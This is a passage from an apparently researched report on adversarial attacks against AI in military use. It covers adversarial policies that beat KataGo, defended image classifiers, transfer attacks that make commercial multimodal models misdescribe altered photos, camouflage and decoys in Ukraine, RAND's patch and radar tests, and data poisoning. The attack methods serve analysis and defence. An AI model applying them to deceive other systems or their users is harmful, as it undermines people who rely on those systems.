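Not every crafted input exploits fragile features of the data, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls inputs "adversarial bugs" if they instead exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that fragile features are less useful than natural ones. If they were equally useful, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations of images from them alone, and the paper concludes that it can't.

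A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. ResNet-18, a common image recogniser, tells apart 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. The features then can't all point in independent directions, and each one leaks slightly into the others. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, the network's reading of feature j is

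```
reading of j  =  a_j  +  sum over the other features of  a_i × (v_i · v_j)
```

Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the total interference between features stays small. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that an attacker can make it large by activating combinations of features that never occur in natural images. This would also explain why the alterations look like noise to people, since they work through features unrelated to the target. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested the idea in toy models and in ResNet-18, and concluded that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

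These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for an attacker. A bug in one set of weights is of little use to an attacker who doesn't have those weights, and the next update may remove it. A fragile feature of the data will probably turn up in any model trained on similar images, including one the attacker has never seen or the owner hasn't built yet.

### When the crafted input is an opponent's behaviour

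When a system reacts to an opponent, the opponent's behavior is one of its inputs. An attacker can craft that behavior to make the system err, without falsifying what the system sees. Researchers call such a strategy an adversarial policy.

The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used only legal moves to attack KataGo, then the strongest openly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and combines this with a search through possible continuations. The attackers could run the network on any position but couldn't read its weights.

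The attacking program learned from scratch by playing against frozen copies of KataGo. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own side of each game, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It started against early, weak versions and moved to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

The first successful attacker tricked the Go program KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a hand-written rule against early passing.

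Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the amended program, and it found a different attack. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99 percent until very late, often one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3 percent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

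The attacking program plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. Its training used about 14 percent of the computing power that went into training KataGo, and focused entirely on exploiting a weakness in KataGo's play.

The attack transferred much better as an idea that a person could adapt than as a fixed program. Without further training, the attacking program won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method by studying the game records. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran, and he won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

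The attacker gets KataGo to make a long series of its own choices that end in the result the attacker wants, which is more control than causing one wrong label. But the attacker can reach only this sort of result, and finding the attack took over 2,000 days of processor time against a copy of KataGo. A military opponent would first have to capture or buy a copy of its target.

### How the defended Go programs fared

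KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and it won 47 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then made a more systematic attempt. They tested later versions of KataGo with this extra training. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve, and they built a professional-level program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case KataGo's convolutional design was to blame. Against each defence they trained new attackers:

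| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

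Almost all the new attackers used some variant of the ring. The exception, which won 91 percent of its games, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then exploited a rule against repeating positions. People found the variants about equally easy to counter, but each was almost a new problem for the defended programs.

The defences were partly effective. The program from the nine rounds lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to attackers it had already met, and the win rate of one of the new attackers fell from 81 percent to 4 percent when the defender searched 4,096 positions instead of 512. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power compared with finding it, and that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the possible ones. In their own work, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing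 power as training against them.

Go should have favoured the defender. The program was far better than any human, the attacker could only place stones or pass, and the rules never changed. An opponent in a war has far more options.

### Image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The standard measure of progress is robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker with full knowledge of the model has altered each one within a fixed limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks it for CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255 per colour value. As of April 2026, an ordinary model scored 94.78 percent on clean images and 0.0 percent on attacked ones, while the best defended model scored 93.68 and 73.71 percent. Defences have improved a lot since 2018, when the leading model scored 44.04 percent under attack, but the top entries date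 from 2024. With 100 classes instead of ten, the best robust accuracy is 42.66 percent.

Scores like these are upper limits, since a better attack can lower them. One model on the leaderboard scored 75.28 percent under the standard set of attacks but 73.10 percent under a stronger attack.

Larger photographs are no easier to defend. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested a range of defended ImageNet models, limiting changes to each image to half of what is allowed on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of one of the better models, from 2024, fell from 79.1 percent on clean images to 53.1 percent under attack.

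Defended models are also less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models, none newer than 2024, with undefended models of the same or similar design. On ordinary images, the defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. An army using a defended model would have lower accuracy on every flight, including those on which nobody attacks the model.

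More computing power alone probably won't close the gap. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that more computing power improves robust accuracy more slowly than it improves ordinary accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which produced the leaderboard's best model, estimated that matching people on CIFAR-10 with the methods of the time would take 25,000 top-end processors about 3,000 years. People score only about 90 percent, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer look like their labels. The benchmark therefore somewhat overstates how badly the models do.

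An enemy with paint and netting isn't limited to pixel changes of 8/255 and doesn't know the model's weights. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) came closer to that situation in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 models on plainly visible changes, such as coloured geometric masks, added objects, blur and unusual artistic styles, none of them computed for a particular model. The average attack success rate fell by about 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training images. By their formula, it falls from about 36 percent with 1.2 million images to 23 percent with 22 billion. It fell more with model size, by about 13 points for each tenfold increase, and the best model, DINOv2-G, failed on only 10.3 percent of the attacks. Six people shown masked images stayed above 93 percent accuracy even with the heaviest masks.

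### Models that read images and text

Researchers now mostly use transfer to attack commercial models that answer questions about pictures, which means they craft the altered image on public encoders that stand in for the target. The attacker picks a photograph to alter and a second one whose content the model should report, then adjusts the first until the encoders convert it into nearly the same numbers as the second. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, and an altered pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. The researchers used the models' ordinary browser versions, so the alterations survived whatever processing those sites apply to an uploaded image.

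*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of images on each of five models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. Its attack got the attacker's chosen content into the model's description 66.7 percent of the time on average. On one GPT-5.6 version, the success rate rose from 25.0 percent with the best earlier method to 55.7 percent with the new one, so a model that appears to resist existing attacks may still be vulnerable to later ones.

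Success rates depend heavily on how closely the description has to match the attacker's picture. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also scored its attack with a strict similarity threshold of 0.9. By that standard it succeeded 3.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.2 and 15 percent on Claude Opus 4.6 in thinking mode, the highest rate in the comparison. The two papers used different models and methods, so the 66.7 and 15 percent figures aren't directly comparable. Still, many of the successes in this literature are probably loose matches, which may be enough to hide a tank but not to plant a detailed false report.

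Letting a model reason before it answers did not reliably protect it. Under the strict threshold, thinking mode lowered the attack's success rate slightly on GPT-5.4, from 3.8 to 3.3 percent, but raised it on Claude Opus 4.6, from 12.1 to 15 percent. If the encoder has already represented the panda as a dog, the model's reasoning starts from that error.

Newer models aren't always harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small GPT-5 models resisted transferred attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models. But in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), the attack produced the attacker's chosen content 69.2 percent of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 percent on Claude 4.7. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) cautions that such rates, measured on particular models and settings, don't establish that every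 other model is equally vulnerable. Providers also update their services without notice, which can change the result of the same test.

The danger to a military user depends on how images reach the model. A drone's camera creates its own image files, so an enemy on the ground can't set their pixels. But a decision-support system that collects photographs from social media takes in files made by others, so an enemy can use these attacks on it almost exactly as the researchers did.

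## Camouflage, decoys and patches on the battlefield

An enemy on the ground can mislead a drone's detector only by changing what the camera films. Netting, stripes and computed patterns can all make a detector miss a tank, but for different reasons.

Ordinary camouflage, such as netting over a tank, removes information from the image. It works on any observer that relies on the same kind of light, so neither a person nor a current model can find the tank, and next year's model probably won't do much better.

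White stripes painted on a tank leave it in plain view and may even make it stand out. But the tank no longer looks like those in the model's training images, so it is out of distribution. The painter needs only a rough idea of what was in those images, but can't predict the model's output, which might be a bus, nothing at all, or still a tank.

An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to fool a model, using gradient methods like those in the previous section on the model itself or a stand-in. Unlike stripes, a patch can be designed to cause a chosen error. Designing one takes far more knowledge, and the pattern has to still work when printed, at a distance and in changing light.

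An experiment can separate these effects with two comparisons. If people also miss the tank, the cause is camouflage. If a plain sheet of the same size works as well as the patch, computing the patch's pattern added nothing. Battlefield reports rarely allow either comparison.

### Tyres and painted bombers at Engels

In August 2023, satellite pictures of Engels-2, a Russian bomber base about 300 miles from Ukraine, began to show parked aircraft with coverings that were later identified as tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* counted at least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on top.

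The evidence for Russia's purpose is circumstantial. Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to strike targets on land. A Ukrainian official told the outlet that the missile flies to an area by GPS, then uses an infrared seeker to look for a match with an image loaded before launch. Missiles of this kind generally abort if they find no match. Crude drones had repeatedly attacked the base before then, but no tyres had appeared. However, the adapted Neptune had a range of about 250 miles and would have needed further changes to reach Engels. Some observers thought the tyres were simply physical protection against drones.

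A seeker can compare its view with a stored picture without using machine learning. If Russia had such seekers in mind, the tyres would have worked against hand-written rules too, so they are weak evidence about machine learning.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned the tyres in a September 2024 talk about AI. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats her remarks as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but in the words it quotes, she said only that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. She didn't describe Russian intentions or any missile that missed. The drawbacks are easier to establish. Crews have to remove the tyres before each flight and put them back afterwards, and tyres would feed any fire that a small drone started.

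By September 29, 2023, the painted outline of a Tu-95 bomber had also appeared on the apron (the paved area where aircraft park) at Engels air base, and a second was partly finished. Payne (2023) notes in *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron* that the finished outline had tyres on it, like the real bomber next to it. A decoy like this has the opposite aim to camouflage, because it is meant to make the observer report something that isn't there.

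Payne thought the outline might be intended for satellites, drone operators or missile seekers, and doubted it would work well on any of them. Sharp commercial satellite images reveal the difference between paint and an aircraft, and radar images would show that the outline is flat. From a shallow angle, it no longer looks like an aircraft. It might still fool a low-resolution satellite, or a cheap camera at night.

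### Striped trucks and Hornet drones

The striped trucks are a better test of learned systems, because some of the drones that target them use image-recognition software. Photographs of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks covered in white patterns began to circulate in late May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, one with zebra stripes and one with leaf-like swirls, both extending over the wheels and tyres.

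Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply traffic up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone. The Hornet reportedly costs $6,000, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The operator reportedly selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone flies into it.

Russia's intent is clearer here than at Engels. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) reports that Russian military bloggers who shared the photographs said the paint was an attempt to confuse drone guidance, and one mentioned the Hornet by name. Bloggers don't speak for the army, but it is hard to think of another reason to make a supply truck so conspicuous.

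Accounts differ on which part of the attack the paint would disrupt. The blogger who named the Hornet pointed to the last phase of flight, when the drone steers itself. Newdick thinks the paint is meant to avoid detection earlier, while software is searching the road. If the software misses the truck, the operator can still spot it, and stripes make it easier to see. In the last phase, the software only has to follow an object the operator has already chosen, and bold stripes might help it do so. The paint should therefore be most useful when nobody is watching the video.

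That probably wasn't the usual situation in mid-2026. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. According to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), remote operators still flew battlefield drones in July.

The public evidence about the paint's effect consists of opinions. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports that Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the stripes would not prevent strikes in any way. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and gave no figures. One of the Russian bloggers also doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks it may be more effective than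 many people realise. In many cases a thermal camera would still reveal the vehicle, since stripes don't hide a hot engine.

Dazzle paint is much older than computer vision. Norman Wilkinson, a British artist, devised it in 1917 to protect ships from German submarines. Ships were still visible, but the paint was meant to make it hard for someone at a periscope to judge their range and heading, which a submarine crew needed to aim.

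### Why one pattern doesn't last

Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to work only briefly. Engineers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, the painters would change the pattern, and the cycle would repeat. Newdick suggests that engineers could also teach drones to look for the stripes, which would then give the truck away because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warns in the Modern Ghana article that a model trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a similar logo on a civilian vehicle.

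Paint that works only briefly can still be useful if repainting is faster than retraining. Moore complained that retraining might take six months, and that the adversary could put something else on the wings the next day. If a repaint takes a day, the painter is ahead nearly all the time when retraining takes months, but the paint may not be worth the trouble when retraining takes a weekend. The Brave1 spokesman said Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting, but wouldn't give details. RFE/RL suggests that the swirls may have been Russia's next step after the stripes, but Newdick had pictures of both by June 1, so they may simply be by different painters.

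Engineers could also train a model on images of a truck in thousands of random paint schemes, rather than respond to each pattern separately, so that only shape and surroundings remained reliable clues. Newdick notes that developers can train such models quickly in a digital environment, but that it's unclear how hard it would be to cover an unlimited number of patterns. The Go programs in the previous section are a reason for caution, since they were still vulnerable to variants of an attack after training against one form of it.

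### RAND's test of what the attacker needs to know

None of these reports suggests that anyone computed the patterns on the trucks. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues asked whether computed attacks could hide something valuable from military AI. In their scenario, Red has an asset to hide, and Blue searches for it with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. Red can change objects and signals but can't get into Blue's network. They reasoned that an intruder who could edit Blue's images could also do more destructive things.

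They began with the value of intelligence about the model. Their stand-in for Blue's system was a small image classifier that got 73 percent of its test images right. They then attacked it with the one-step gradient method, giving Red different amounts of knowledge:

| What Red knows | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
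| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

The classifier had ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Even an attacker who knew nothing about the model reduced its accuracy almost to that level. In Zhang and colleagues' results, complete secrecy improved Blue's accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. They acknowledge that this advantage was minor and expect it to vary from case to case, but still recommend that armed forces protect their models' weights and training data.

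The test probably overstates what an ignorant attacker could do to a real system. It used CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels square, and Red could change every pixel. Red's training images also came from the same collection as Blue's, which may have made the stand-in model unusually similar to the target. But blurring Red's training images to imitate a different sensor raised Blue's accuracy only from 18 to 20 percent.

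Two defences gave disappointing results in tests. Blue could train several models and keep spares in case the enemy stole one, but this meant dividing the training data between them. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored 10 to 12 percent under the black-box attack, worse than the single model. Shuffling the pixels of every image in a secret order made the attacks much less effective, but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 percent.

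### A printed patch on a Jeep

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote property with desert, dense foliage and a few buildings while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They put patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. They then ran the footage through three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images. The researchers had full knowledge of the detectors when they computed the patches.

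Patches added digitally to images from the training sets cut detection to nearly zero. The printed patches had much less effect. In the example frames, taken from about 100 feet, the detectors drew boxes around two objects where there was one Jeep. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly, and the effect disappeared. The footage was hard for the detectors even without patches. None of the three detectors had a "Jeep" class, two had not been trained on desert images, and one often labeled the Jeep a building. But all three located it in most of the unpatched frames.

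Zhang and colleagues estimated that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take patches at least the size of football fields. They concluded that the method could work only for objects that rarely move, not for a vehicle with a patch on its roof.

The height limit applies to their camera, however. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give a more general way to calculate how much of a pattern gets through:

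```
pattern cells per image pixel  =  R × g / s
```

Here R is the number of cells across the pattern, s is the pattern's width in metres, and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a two-metre decal with 256 cells across and a camera at 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, the result is about 7.2. The camera averages roughly seven cells into each pixel, and the pattern is only 36 pixels wide in the image the model receives.

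Height affects the result only through g. A long lens can give a high-flying aircraft the same detail as a small drone at 100 feet, and the camera would then capture the patch too. Blue can therefore protect itself with a detector that recognises vehicles from very few pixels, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, because the enemy then needs a coarser and larger pattern. Attack drones differ from surveillance aircraft because they end their flight well below 100 feet, though an operator may have picked the target long before that.

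### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also argue that video defeats patches. Suppose a patch works on 99 percent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second. The detector then finds the vehicle in one frame out of a hundred:

```
average wait for a sighting              =  1 / (30 × 0.01)  ≈  3.3 seconds
chance of staying unseen for T seconds   =  0.99^(30 × T)
```

The vehicle has about a 5 percent chance of staying unseen for ten seconds of video and about a one in 70 million chance for a minute. For an even chance of staying unseen for a minute, it would need a patch that worked on 99.96 percent of frames. Zhang and colleagues judge that one sighting every 3.3 seconds is enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle.

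According to an endnote, the figure assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that failure in one frame has no bearing on the next. This assumption is unlikely to hold. At thirty frames a second, a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves less than half a metre between frames, and the light, height and angle hardly change. If the patch works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. The Jeep footage supports this, because success depended on altitude, which changes little between frames.

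Correlation between frames doesn't change the average detection rate. The detector still finds the vehicle in 1 percent of frames, but those frames come in clusters. If each cluster lasts a second, the vehicle is detected for an average of one second in every hundred. If conditions stay the same for a whole pass of the drone, the patch could work from start to finish on 99 passes out of 100 and fail throughout the other one. The same 99 percent that looked hopeless above would then give a tank crew with one road to cross very good odds.

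Clusters can also help the defender. Detectors produce false boxes, so tracking software often waits for several detections close together before it reports an object. Suppose it requires detections in three of five consecutive frames. If errors were independent, a detector with a 1 percent hit rate would meet that requirement only about once every hour and a half. With one-second clusters, it would do so about every 100 seconds. The 3.3-second figure therefore applies only to software that acts on single detections, which produces more false alarms.

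The arithmetic therefore doesn't show that patches fail against video, but it does suggest that changing the drone's height and angle could defend against them by breaking up the correlation. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar defence in software, which enlarges and shrinks each frame, runs separate detectors on the different sizes, and combines the results.

### Radar and intercepted speech

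Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from reflected radio pulses, so paint doesn't affect it. To interfere with it, Red has to send energy back to the receiver. The simplest way is with a corner reflector, a cheap three-sided piece of metal that shows up as a bright spot. A reflector a foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres.

Zhang and colleagues tested these reflectors only in simulation. They trained a detector on radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle pasted into larger scenes. Its mean average precision, which measures how well it finds and identifies the vehicles, was 57 percent. Reflectors placed at the centre of the vehicles reduced this to 32 percent, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back up to 56 percent. The researchers expect a large enough reflector to hide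 a vehicle completely, but its brightness would also attract attention and might lead someone to check the spot with a camera.

Retraining helps only after somebody notices the problem. Zhang and colleagues estimate that deciding on a response takes days or weeks and that a software update takes hours. How long detection takes depends largely on luck and on how often people check the system's work. A missed vehicle doesn't generate an alert, so an attack that hides things could last a long time if nobody checks the system.

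In their test on intercepted speech, the crude methods worked best. They used a model that recognises speakers by voice and tested it on Mandarin recordings from 100 people:

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate by a tenth was enough to significantly reduce accuracy, though listeners couldn't hear the difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the computed attack, which its inventors designed for a different task, fooling transcription. It gave far more control there. The researchers recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and altered it so that the software wrote "continue forward", while people heard no difference. None of the physical patches came close to letting an attacker choose the meaning of the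 error in this way.

But that attack required full knowledge of the model and a direct digital path to it. When the researchers played the altered audio into a microphone and sent it by radio, noise destroyed the effect. The software couldn't accurately transcribe even unaltered recordings over their radio link. Zhang and colleagues still saw more risk here than in the camera and radar tests. They cite FAKEBOB, an attack that requires only queries to the model. It succeeded in 70 to 100 percent of tests through the air, though in a laboratory without background noise. Blue could also use statistics to detect the static, muted and low-rate recordings, but the computed ones were much harder to distinguish from normal speech.

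### Combining sensors

Zhang and colleagues expect sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, to defeat most of these attacks, since a printed patch can't fool radar or hide a radio signal. Their evidence is a civilian accident that shows how fusion can fail, and they ran no experiments to test their expectation.

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Researchers interpreted the accident report as showing that two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote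 among the three would have failed too.

Suppose each of three sensors misses a vehicle 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote then misses it 2.8 percent of the time. If a patch always defeats the camera, both other sensors have to detect the vehicle, and the vote misses it 19 percent of the time. Accepting a detection from any one sensor would cut that to 1 percent, but anything that tricks one sensor into detecting a vehicle would then raise a false alarm. Sensors can also fail together, as in Tempe. If their ordinary failures always coincided, all three miss rates would be 10 percent, the same as for a single sensor.

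Zhang and colleagues recommend that the software keep a running model of the objects around it and match each new detection to them, even when the classification changes. Uber made a similar change after the accident, and US investigators reported that the updated software would have prevented the collision.

### What RAND left out

The study covers only attempts to hide. The researchers excluded decoys because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. They also excluded attacks delivered through Blue's network and tested only a few of the possible combinations of model and attack. On this evidence, they fairly conclude that attempts to hide pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, but that conclusion doesn't extend to deception.

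Decoys may be considerably easier than camouflage because they can succeed in a few frames, while a pattern that hides a truck has to work in nearly all of them. On RAND's assumptions, an object that fools the detector in 1 percent of frames produces a false sighting every 3.3 seconds. Each one may take up some of an analyst's time, and enough of them could lead Blue to stop using the system. Zhang and colleagues point out that false sightings also give Blue examples to train on immediately. People also help defend against decoys. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an adversary would quickly discount an inflatable F-35, and that decoys have to imitate an aircraft's signature and the activity around it.

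### Physical trials in 2026

Later trials have produced mixed results. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked YOLOv3, an older detector that they had adapted to find cars from above, with full knowledge of the model. In digital tests, strips around the car worked best, cutting the detector's score for the presence of an object by an average of 85.51 percent. An attacker who relied on those tests would have chosen the wrong design, because when the patches were printed, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof worked better. The camera could see it more consistently.

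Woo and Lee report an "objectness score ratio" of 0.197 to 0.343 for the printed roof patch. If this compares the score with and without the patch, as the name suggests, the detector retained about a fifth to a third of its confidence. Whether it still reports the car depends on the threshold its owner has set. A lower threshold would recover some of the missed cars but also produce more false detections. The attack aimed only to suppress detection, not to make the car look like something else.

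Shrestha and colleagues compared computed roof decals with a plain object, a control that most claims about patches need. They computed the decals on two models and tested them in simulation under 13 conditions, covering detectors and models that label every pixel. Most of the apparent success against detectors came from putting any object of that size on the roof, and the computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points. Researchers therefore have to show that a plain sheet doesn't cause the same drop in a detector's confidence before they credit the pattern.

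Shrestha and colleagues measured the colours their printer could produce and restricted the pattern to those. The restriction made the attack stronger on three of the six standard pixel-labelling models and weaker on some of the others.

The RAND researchers printed the decals and tried them on real vehicles, but detected no effect. The test was too small to rule one out, since the true success rate could have been as high as 13.3 percent. The simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so the result is consistent with either a useless patch or an accurate simulation. The researchers cite a 2022 trial by Du and colleagues in which patches on and near cars did work against an overhead detector, and another by Hartnett and colleagues that found such attacks much harder than earlier work had suggested. Hartnett also worked on the RAND study.

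Woo and Lee also mention a printed attack by Long and colleagues that disrupts tracking as well as detection, so the software can no longer tell which object is which from one frame to the next. Such an attack would weaken the defence that RAND expected from video, because it targets the step that links separate sightings.

### Images from satellites

Software that analyses satellite images has the same basic weakness as a drone's detector. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article on threats to such software, cites experiments with physical patches, backdoors and stolen copies of models. The most precise attacks change the image after the satellite has taken it. Shrestha and colleagues describe one by Bai and colleagues that made a model mislabel one chosen class of object while its accuracy on the other classes stayed within 2 percent of normal. But attackers need access to the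 image file before it reaches the analyst.

The main obstacle to fooling satellites with a patch on the ground is size. The sharpest commercial satellite images show about 30 centimetres of ground per pixel, so a two-metre decal would be about seven pixels wide. To span 36 pixels, as it did in the drone example, it would have to be nearly 11 metres wide. That is too big for a truck, but it would fit on a bomber's wings or the concrete next to the aircraft. Shrestha and colleagues cite work by Lian and colleagues in which a background patch away from the target was enough to suppress detection. The painted apron at Engels would have been large enough for such a patch.

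None of the physical trials above photographed a patch from orbit, so it is uncertain whether a patch would still work despite haze, changing sunlight and the processing that satellite companies apply to their images. The attacker would also have to fool people and other sensors. An 11-metre block of coloured noise on an airfield is obvious to anyone who looks at the picture, and paint doesn't hide an aircraft from a radar satellite.

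## Poisoned training data: how it works and how much it takes

Patches and crafted inputs target a model that is already trained, while data poisoning acts during training. The owner runs the training and sets the weights, so the attacker can influence the model only through the examples the owner trains on.

This gives poisoning two levels. Let D be the clean data, P the poison, and w_P the weights that come out of training on both:

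```
owner:     w_P  =  the weights that minimise the loss over D and P together
attacker:  choose P to minimise  loss( answer of the model with weights w_P on x, t )
```

Here x is an image the attacker cares about, such as one of a particular tank, and t is the wrong label the attacker wants the model to give it. The attacker looks for training data that will make the owner's model, trained in the normal way, call the tank a bus.

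To find the best poisoned data exactly, an attacker would have to train a new model for every set they consider. Early attacks avoided this by targeting simple models, for which an attacker can calculate the result of training exactly, according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020). Attacks on neural networks have to approximate that result. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes methods that train a model until it stops changing much, adjust the poison, and repeat, as well as shortcuts that skip most of the training. The attacker normally does this on a stand-in model and hopes that the poison also works on the target.

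### One planted point

Suppose a very simple classifier measures one number for each vehicle and picks the class whose average is nearer. Tanks average 4. The training set has 99 buses, which all score 0, so the boundary between the classes is at 2. An attacker now adds one fake bus that scores 100:

```
bus average before  =  (99 × 0) / 99          =  0
bus average after   =  (99 × 0 + 100) / 100   =  1
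boundary after      =  (1 + 4) / 2            =  2.5
```

A tank that scores 2.3 used to count as a tank and now counts as a bus, though nobody touched the tank.

With 9,999 genuine buses, the same fake would move the average by only 0.01. To move it by 1 again, the attacker would need about a hundred such fakes or a single one that scores 10,000. Clean data dilutes the poison, but an attacker can compensate with more fakes or more extreme ones. The owner can cap every score at 10, which limits a single fake among 99 genuine buses to a shift of 0.1. The cap also lowers the score of any genuine bus above 10, so the owner loses some accuracy.

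### Indiscriminate, targeted and clean-label poisoning

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, sort poisoning by what the attacker wants from the trained model:

| Kind | What the attacker wants | What the attacker needs when the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | More errors on ordinary inputs | Nothing |
| Targeted | A chosen error on particular inputs | Those inputs have to turn up as expected |
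| Backdoor | A chosen error on any input with a trigger | The trigger has to be in the input |

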